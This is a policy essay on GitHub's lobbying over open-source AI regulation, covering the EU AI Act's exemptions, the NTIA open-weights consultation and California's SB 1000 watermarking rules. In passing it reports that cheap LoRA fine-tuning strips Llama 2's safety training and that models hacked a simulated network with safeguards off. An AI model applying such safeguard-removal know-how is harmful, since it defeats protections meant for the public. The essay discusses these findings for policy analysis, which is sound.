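Suppose an American non-profit trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens. This takes about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, so the model is general-purpose but far below the systemic-risk threshold. The non-profit uploads it under an open-source licence, with the weights, architecture and instructions for use. If the upload counts as placing the model on the market, the non-profit needs a copyright policy, which includes respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a training summary on the AI Office's template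 and cooperate with the authorities if they ask. It does not have to draw up technical documentation or appoint an EU representative.

Most people who adapt the model also avoid a provider's obligations. Under the guidelines, they become providers of a new model only if they change it significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For this model, that would be 1.8 × 10²³ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

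The non-profit then sells a support contract to a hospital. Under Recital 103, developers lose the open-source exceptions if they monetise a component, "including through the provision of technical support", except in transactions between microenterprises. Read literally, a single contract would again require the non-profit to produce technical documentation, give information to downstream companies and appoint an EU representative. CADE also lists the absence of monetisation among the guidelines' conditions. But the Commission describes open access and use as not having to pay to obtain or use the model, and the non-profit charges for neither, so selling optional support should not remove the exceptions. This matters because selling support is one of the few ways an open-source project can pay its staff without charging for the software.

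Finally, the non-profit trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This puts it in the upper tier, so it must notify the Commission and meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, whatever licence it uses and whether or not it charges anyone. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* includes risk mitigation and incident reporting among these duties. Since the non-profit can't change copies that other people have downloaded, it has to do most of the mitigation before uploading the model.

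### How much of this GitHub caused

Several parts of the final Act match GitHub's requests, but some of these matches predate the joint paper of July 2023. Recitals 89 and 103 are reworked versions of recitals on sharing open-source components that the Parliament had already written. GitHub's earlier lobbying may have contributed to those recitals, since the March 2023 draft by the Parliament's negotiators was close to GitHub's position paper. The joint paper could have had more effect on the two tiers.

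However, others also wanted tiers and lighter rules. Spain, which held the Council's presidency in the second half of 2023, was working on a tiered approach by October. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint position against binding rules for foundation models as such. They preferred to regulate uses and leave the models to codes of conduct. The developers Mistral AI, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, also wanted lighter rules. Mistral had begun giving away its model weights in September, so it had a lot to gain from an open-source exemption. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* mentions the company's own contacts with EU institutions over the summer.

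The three governments together represent nearly half the EU's population, and with one more government they could have blocked the Act in the Council. Their pressure explains the waiver of technical documentation better than the joint paper does, because the paper's signatories had volunteered to write that documentation. GitHub and its allies more plausibly influenced the provisions on tools and components, where no large government had a national champion to protect.

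Even this is an inference, because the negotiators met in private and the final text doesn't show who proposed its wording. Comparing documents can show that GitHub asked for something before lawmakers adopted it, but not what they would have done without GitHub's request.

### Too narrow or too generous

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls the exemption for open-source AI systems "surprisingly limited". It does not cover high-risk systems, banned systems or systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. The exemption is therefore least useful for the AI that people most often use directly. inno3's *Open Source and AI* also criticises the Act's wording for interpreting open source narrowly. GitHub is partly responsible for this narrowness, since its 2022 position paper would have kept high-risk and paid systems within the law.

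The opposite complaint is that the exemption rewards companies for calling restricted models open. To qualify for the exemption under the guidelines, a model's licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and may require only attribution and sharing under similar terms. A developer may verify users for security, but may not unfairly discriminate against them, for example by country. Meta's licence for Llama 2 does not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

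Under this strict rule, BLOOM's developers lose the exemption because they wrote restrictions into the licence to discourage harmful uses. They would have had fewer duties if they had permitted every use. The Commission has a reason to be strict, since any exception for well-meant restrictions would also invite commercial ones, but the rule penalises one of the few precautions available to someone who publishes weights.

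The guidelines do less about companies that publish weights under a permissive licence but withhold the training data and code. Their models qualify for the exemption, although outsiders can't examine the training data as they examined LAION-5B. The public training summary helps a little, but it doesn't replace a searchable dataset.

### The law by December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement.

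Providers can use the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, to show that they comply with the Act. Those who don't sign must show compliance some other way. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign. The Code is less useful for open models below the upper tier, because the Act already waives the documentation duties and the training summary has its own template. It matters much more for open models in the upper tier.

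The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lawmakers left Articles 51 to 55 and the exemptions for research and open-source systems unchanged. They reworded Article 25(4) but kept the exception for general-purpose models, so the problem of the written agreement remains. They extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in more kinds of regulated products, which does not help ordinary research demos, and promised the AI Office adequate resources. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear whether GitHub lobbied on the guidelines, the Code or the Omnibus.

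The change most likely to affect open-source developers is a pair of new bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover banned systems. A developer who never intended a system to produce such images can still break the law if it foreseeably does so "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks adequate safeguards.

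When someone reports misuse, the Omnibus requires only that the developer's response be reasonable given how they released the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example. But a user may be able to switch off an open-source image generator's filter by deleting a few lines of code, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether doing so counts as a significant modification.

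## GitHub on open models in the United States, 2024 to 2026

GitHub's lobbying in Brussels was mostly about who should do the paperwork for an open model, while in Washington the question was whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for a study of that question. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, asked for public comments, and GitHub (2024) replied on 27 March 2024. Two years later GitHub took up a narrower question in California, where a bill on marking AI-generated images would have made developers cut off users who removed the marks.

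### The argument to NTIA

GitHub told NTIA that the evidence did not justify restricting the release of model weights. It returned to the distinction it had drawn in 2022 between a model and a system, and argued that governments should evaluate and regulate systems. It now had better evidence for this. Developers can make a finished model, whether closed or downloadable, more capable by connecting it to tools or to software that directs its work, so testing the model alone misses much of what the resulting system can do.

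This is true, but it complicates the argument for releasing models. If later software can make a model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it, a developer who publishes the weights is taking a risk that nobody can yet measure.

Citing Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), GitHub also wanted policymakers to count only marginal risk, the harm that releasing the weights adds to what closed models, books and web search already make possible. If a fraudster uses an open model to write a thousand phishing emails, for example, the marginal risk is small if a closed chatbot would have written nearly all of them. Fake nude pictures are a harder case for GitHub, because a closed service can refuse to make them, while a downloaded image generator can't be relied on to do so. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000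 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers, reports that people have exploited open-source models to produce such pictures more cheaply and easily.

Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but each publicly released model becomes part of the baseline of what is already available. Each release in a series of slightly more capable models can therefore look harmless compared with the one before.

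GitHub separated reckless use from malicious use. Reckless use means relying on an untrustworthy system, such as a biased model that makes decisions about people. GitHub saw no added risk of reckless use from open weights, and some benefit if the developer also publishes documentation, because companies can use it to better judge where the model will fail.

GitHub accepted that open weights add some risk of malicious use, which covers fraud, hacking, weapons and harassment. How much risk they add depends on what an attacker could do without them. Governments can train their own models, but smaller groups and individuals may not be able to, so a downloaded model could make a real difference to them. GitHub argued that a model supplies only information or code, and that researchers should study every step between that output and any harm. It added in a footnote that there can be fewer steps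 for hacking than for weapons, because a hacker doesn't have to manufacture anything.

GitHub also argued that restrictions in one country would not stop misuse of models from elsewhere. Cybercriminals often work from a different country than their victims, and government-supported teams in China and the United Arab Emirates had already published models with over 100 billion parameters. In 2024 American rules would still have had considerable effect, because Meta, an American company, published some of the most capable open models. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, which makes GitHub's argument much stronger.

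Finally, GitHub claimed that spreading models widely makes society more resilient, because people learn what AI can do and have a reason to protect themselves. It compared this to software security, where many researchers look for flaws, maintainers fix them, and governments find it harder to keep flaws secret for their own attacks. That approach works where someone can write a fix and others can install it, but it would do little against a new pathogen, or for a schoolgirl whose classmates have already shared a fake picture of her.

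### What GitHub conceded

GitHub conceded more about the risks of open models than its conclusion suggests. It wrote that "once released, a model cannot be fully recalled", and that people who build on open weights can leave out the filters and monitoring that closed services often have. It asked for research into making safeguards harder to remove. It also wanted the government to specify which capabilities might weigh against releasing a model openly, which implies that some models could be too dangerous to release that way.

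GitHub also suggested that developers of new kinds of models might release them in stages, for example by offering access through a service before publishing the weights. It meant this concession for "paradigm-shifting" models, and discussed the arrival of modern image generators as a possible past example. A language model that was much better at hacking than the last one would not obviously qualify.

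GitHub did not want developers to use licences to deal with misuse. Some AI researchers had adopted licences, such as BLOOM's, that forbid harmful uses. GitHub called the aim admirable but argued that the terms are often ambiguous and conflict with one another, and that developers may lack the money and motivation to enforce them. It also criticised companies that let the public improve a model but forbid competitors to use it, citing the licences for Llama 2 and Falcon 180B. It argued that neither kind of restriction changes what a malicious user is inclined to do. GitHub preferred "clarity in law, not ambiguity in license terms", a position that became important in California.

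### The case for holding some models back

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues (2023) had set out the opposing view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. They agreed that open release had been good for most software and AI, but argued that some future models could be so capable that the risk of extreme harm would outweigh the benefits. They also argued that developers could get many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving selected researchers access.

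Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, trained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model to stop refusing harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Llama 2 wasn't capable of anything very dangerous, but a developer who publishes a model that is can't count on its safety training to prevent misuse.

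Both sides agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about what to do when evidence is limited. GitHub wanted evidence of harm before any restriction. Seger and colleagues saw reason to be careful before that evidence arrived, because release is permanent. GitHub's rule works well if harms build up slowly and give some warning, but badly if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe.

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024. The report adopted the marginal-risk test. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it recommended none for the time being and advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. GitHub had asked for something close to this, as had many other respondents. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's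 AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models.

All of this evidence dates from 2024 or earlier, and models have become far more capable since. In November 2026, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

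GitHub could cite this in support of its position, since attackers evidently get hold of closed models too and ordinary defences still work. But lower cost is a marginal risk if it allows more attacks, and the harm has appeared in hacking, where GitHub had said in a footnote that there were the fewest obstacles. The agency's account doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without open models.

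*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reported a more worrying result. Two closed OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. OpenAI can keep the safeguards on for its customers, but the developer of an open model with the same ability could not. Open models are only some months behind closed ones.

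### GitHub Models

GitHub told NTIA that it "does not make openly available models directly usable for inference", meaning that visitors could download a model from the site but not run it there. This mattered because GitHub argued that few people can retrain a model, more can write the code to run one, and far more can use a finished app. It therefore advised governments to look closely at services that make models easy to run, particularly those that produce deepfakes.

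The statement was out of date within about four months. On 1 August 2024 GitHub announced GitHub Models, where developers could try models in a web browser or call them from their own programs. The first models included Meta's Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3, whose weights anyone could download, alongside closed models from OpenAI. The statement remained true of models that users uploaded themselves. But GitHub was now running a service of the general type that it had told NTIA to watch, though GitHub Models was very different from an anonymous deepfake app because GitHub chose the models and could block users.

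### California's termination clause

California's AI Transparency Act, which Senator Josh Becker wrote in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to put hidden, machine-readable marks in the images, video and audio their systems produce. It does not cover text. The marks identify the system and its developer. Becker's bill SB 1000 revised the Act in 2026. CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks California legislation, shows how the wording changed.

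| | Act before SB 1000 | June 2026 draft | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Over 1 million monthly users | Any that the public in California can access | Any that the public in California can access |
| What the licence must contain | A duty to keep the system able to mark content | A duty to comply with the Act, and the developer's right to terminate | No required terms, but the developer must tell licensees about their duties |
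| If the developer learns that a licensee has broken the rules | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licensee's authorisation within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the licence is revoked | Stop using or sharing it, including copies, after termination | After a notice, fix it or stop, and report back within 96 hours |

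In late June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, in a letter asking for changes. GitHub called the problem "narrow but important" in its announcement. Open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so a company can build on somebody's code without worrying that the author will withdraw it. A duty to revoke licences would remove that assurance. GitHub added that the duty was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

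GitHub proposed following the EU's code of practice on marking AI content instead. Under that code, according to GitHub, open-source developers do enough if they describe good practice to downstream users in their documentation. The EU's and California's rules are similar enough for this to be a reasonable model. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the European working group, who called the EU's marking rules "aligned" with California's.

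GitHub's announcement made the duty to revoke licences sound broader than it was. Under the June draft, a developer had to act only against an identifiable licensee that it knew had broken the rules, and did not have to monitor anyone. A volunteer who uploaded a model and never learned of a violation would not have had to revoke a licence. The better objection was to the compulsory licence terms, because that volunteer would have needed a licence allowing termination even if nobody misused the model.

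### Kühn's rebuttal

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free and open-source software, was already urging programmers to leave GitHub. On 3 July, Bradley Kühn (2026) made the Conservancy's case against the letter in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He thought the Act was good for users and accused the companies of using open source as an excuse to avoid work.

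Kühn argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI system is open source. Most run on a company's servers, with only a thin proprietary interface on the user's computer, and GitHub had not named one open-source system that the law would obstruct. GitHub should have given an example, such as FLUX.1 [schnell], an image generator whose weights Black Forest Labs released under the open-source Apache licence in 2024. Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters to send to Becker, is more careful and denies only that the companies release any "end-to-end" system as open source. Weights released without their training data may well fail that test, but the clause would still have affected their licence.

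Kühn accepted that permissive licences such as MIT, which let people do almost anything with the software, are irrevocable. But he said they also let a distributor add its own terms, so GitHub could release its Copilot assistant under the MIT licence with an extra term to satisfy California.

Adding the extra term is legally possible, but it would forbid one kind of modification, so the result would no longer be open source. Someone raised this objection in the replies to Software Freedom Conservancy's (2026) social media post of Kühn's article. Kühn showed that companies could still publish their models, but GitHub had complained that they could not do so under open-source licences.

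Copyleft licences such as the General Public License (GPL) require anyone who passes on the software to keep it free. Kühn pointed out that the GPL already ends for anyone who breaks its terms, so it is irrevocable only for those who comply. Under another clause, a distributor who can't satisfy both the GPL and other legal obligations may not distribute the software at all.

He was right that GitHub had oversimplified what "irrevocable" means. But the GPL ends when somebody breaks its terms, and removing a watermark does not break them. As the same critic wrote, a developer who terminated an open-source licence for that reason would be the one in breach. The clause on conflicting obligations helps even less, because by Kühn's own reading it would not make the two compatible but would require everyone from the original company down to its licensees to stop distributing the software.

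Kühn's last answer was that if a court found a conflict, the GPL's authors could allow an additional term. They could, but this would mean rewriting a licence to suit one state's law, and it would not help projects that use other licences.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained the June wording as an attempt to fit "common licensing practices". Lawmakers had apparently tried to solve the problem but misunderstood how open-source licences work. The critic therefore also went too far in calling the clause a deliberate attack on open source.

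WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that helps people record and verify video evidence, offered a more practical defence of termination. It found Kühn persuasive and urged Becker on 17 August to keep the clause. It was concerned about a licensee who strips the marking out of a system and carries on using it. The original developer has complied and the big platforms' duties don't apply to the licensee, so termination would be the only remedy. GitHub's reply that the Act already covers people who modify systems answers this concern if the licensee opens the modified system to the public, but not if the licensee keeps it private and publishes only the pictures.

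### What California enacted

Lawmakers replaced the clause four days after WITNESS wrote. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 25 August by 72 votes to 0, the Senate agreed two days later, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. It took effect immediately, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes.

Suppose a student publishes an image generator under the Apache licence, and a company removes the marking code and uses the generator to make advertisements. The June draft would have barred the student from using the plain Apache licence. The law as signed requires the student to tell licensees about their duties, and a note beside the download might be enough. If the student learns of the removal, they have 72 hours to notify the company. The company must then restore the marks or stop using the system, and report back within 96 hours.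 If it does neither, or does not reply, the student must report it to the state's Attorney General.

This solves most of the problem GitHub raised. The licence stays irrevocable, and the law requires the company to stop. This matches GitHub's position to NTIA that public policy, and not licences, should deal with misuse. The new wording also meets much of WITNESS's concern, because a licensee must fix the system or stop even if it keeps the system private. But GitHub did not get the lighter European approach it had proposed, since a developer who knows of a violation has to do more than write good documentation.

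The coalition probably helped bring about the change. According to CalMatters, the Assembly wrote in its analysis of the final bill that the bill addresses "stakeholder concerns" and accounts for "common digital licensing practices", which is very close to GitHub's complaint. However, in June, before GitHub announced the letter, the technology trade group TechNet had objected to making developers police their licensees.

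The law is still demanding for small developers. Lawmakers removed the threshold of a million users, which extended the Act to hobbyists who publish image generators. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. GitHub's announcement did not object to this, although the company had spent years in Brussels asking for lighter rules for volunteers. The marks must also be "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. Anyone who has an image generator's weights and code may be able to disable its marking, so it is unclear how much the law can require of an open developer.

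### GitHub's own exposure

GitHub also has a direct interest in who must mark content. From 1 January 2027, California Legislature's *AB 853* forbids hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative AI system that does not place the required marks. Hosting platforms include any website that offers the source code or weights of such a system for download, including GitHub and Hugging Face. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) records that the bill became law in October 2025, months before Becker introduced SB 1000.

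When lawmakers wrote this duty, the marking rules applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, so the duty covered few of the systems on a host's platform. SB 1000 extended those rules to every publicly accessible system that makes images, video or audio, which also expanded the host's duty. GitHub's announcement did not mention the duty. In 2022, by contrast, GitHub had publicly asked European lawmakers to state that platforms like itself were not distributors.

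The word "knowingly" should protect GitHub from having to inspect every upload, but it offers less protection once somebody reports a particular repository. GitHub will then have to either check whether the system marks its output or remove the repository. The possible penalty is also unclear. A host that breaks the rule is liable for $5,000 per violation, but the provision that counts each day as a separate violation lists developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not hosting platforms.
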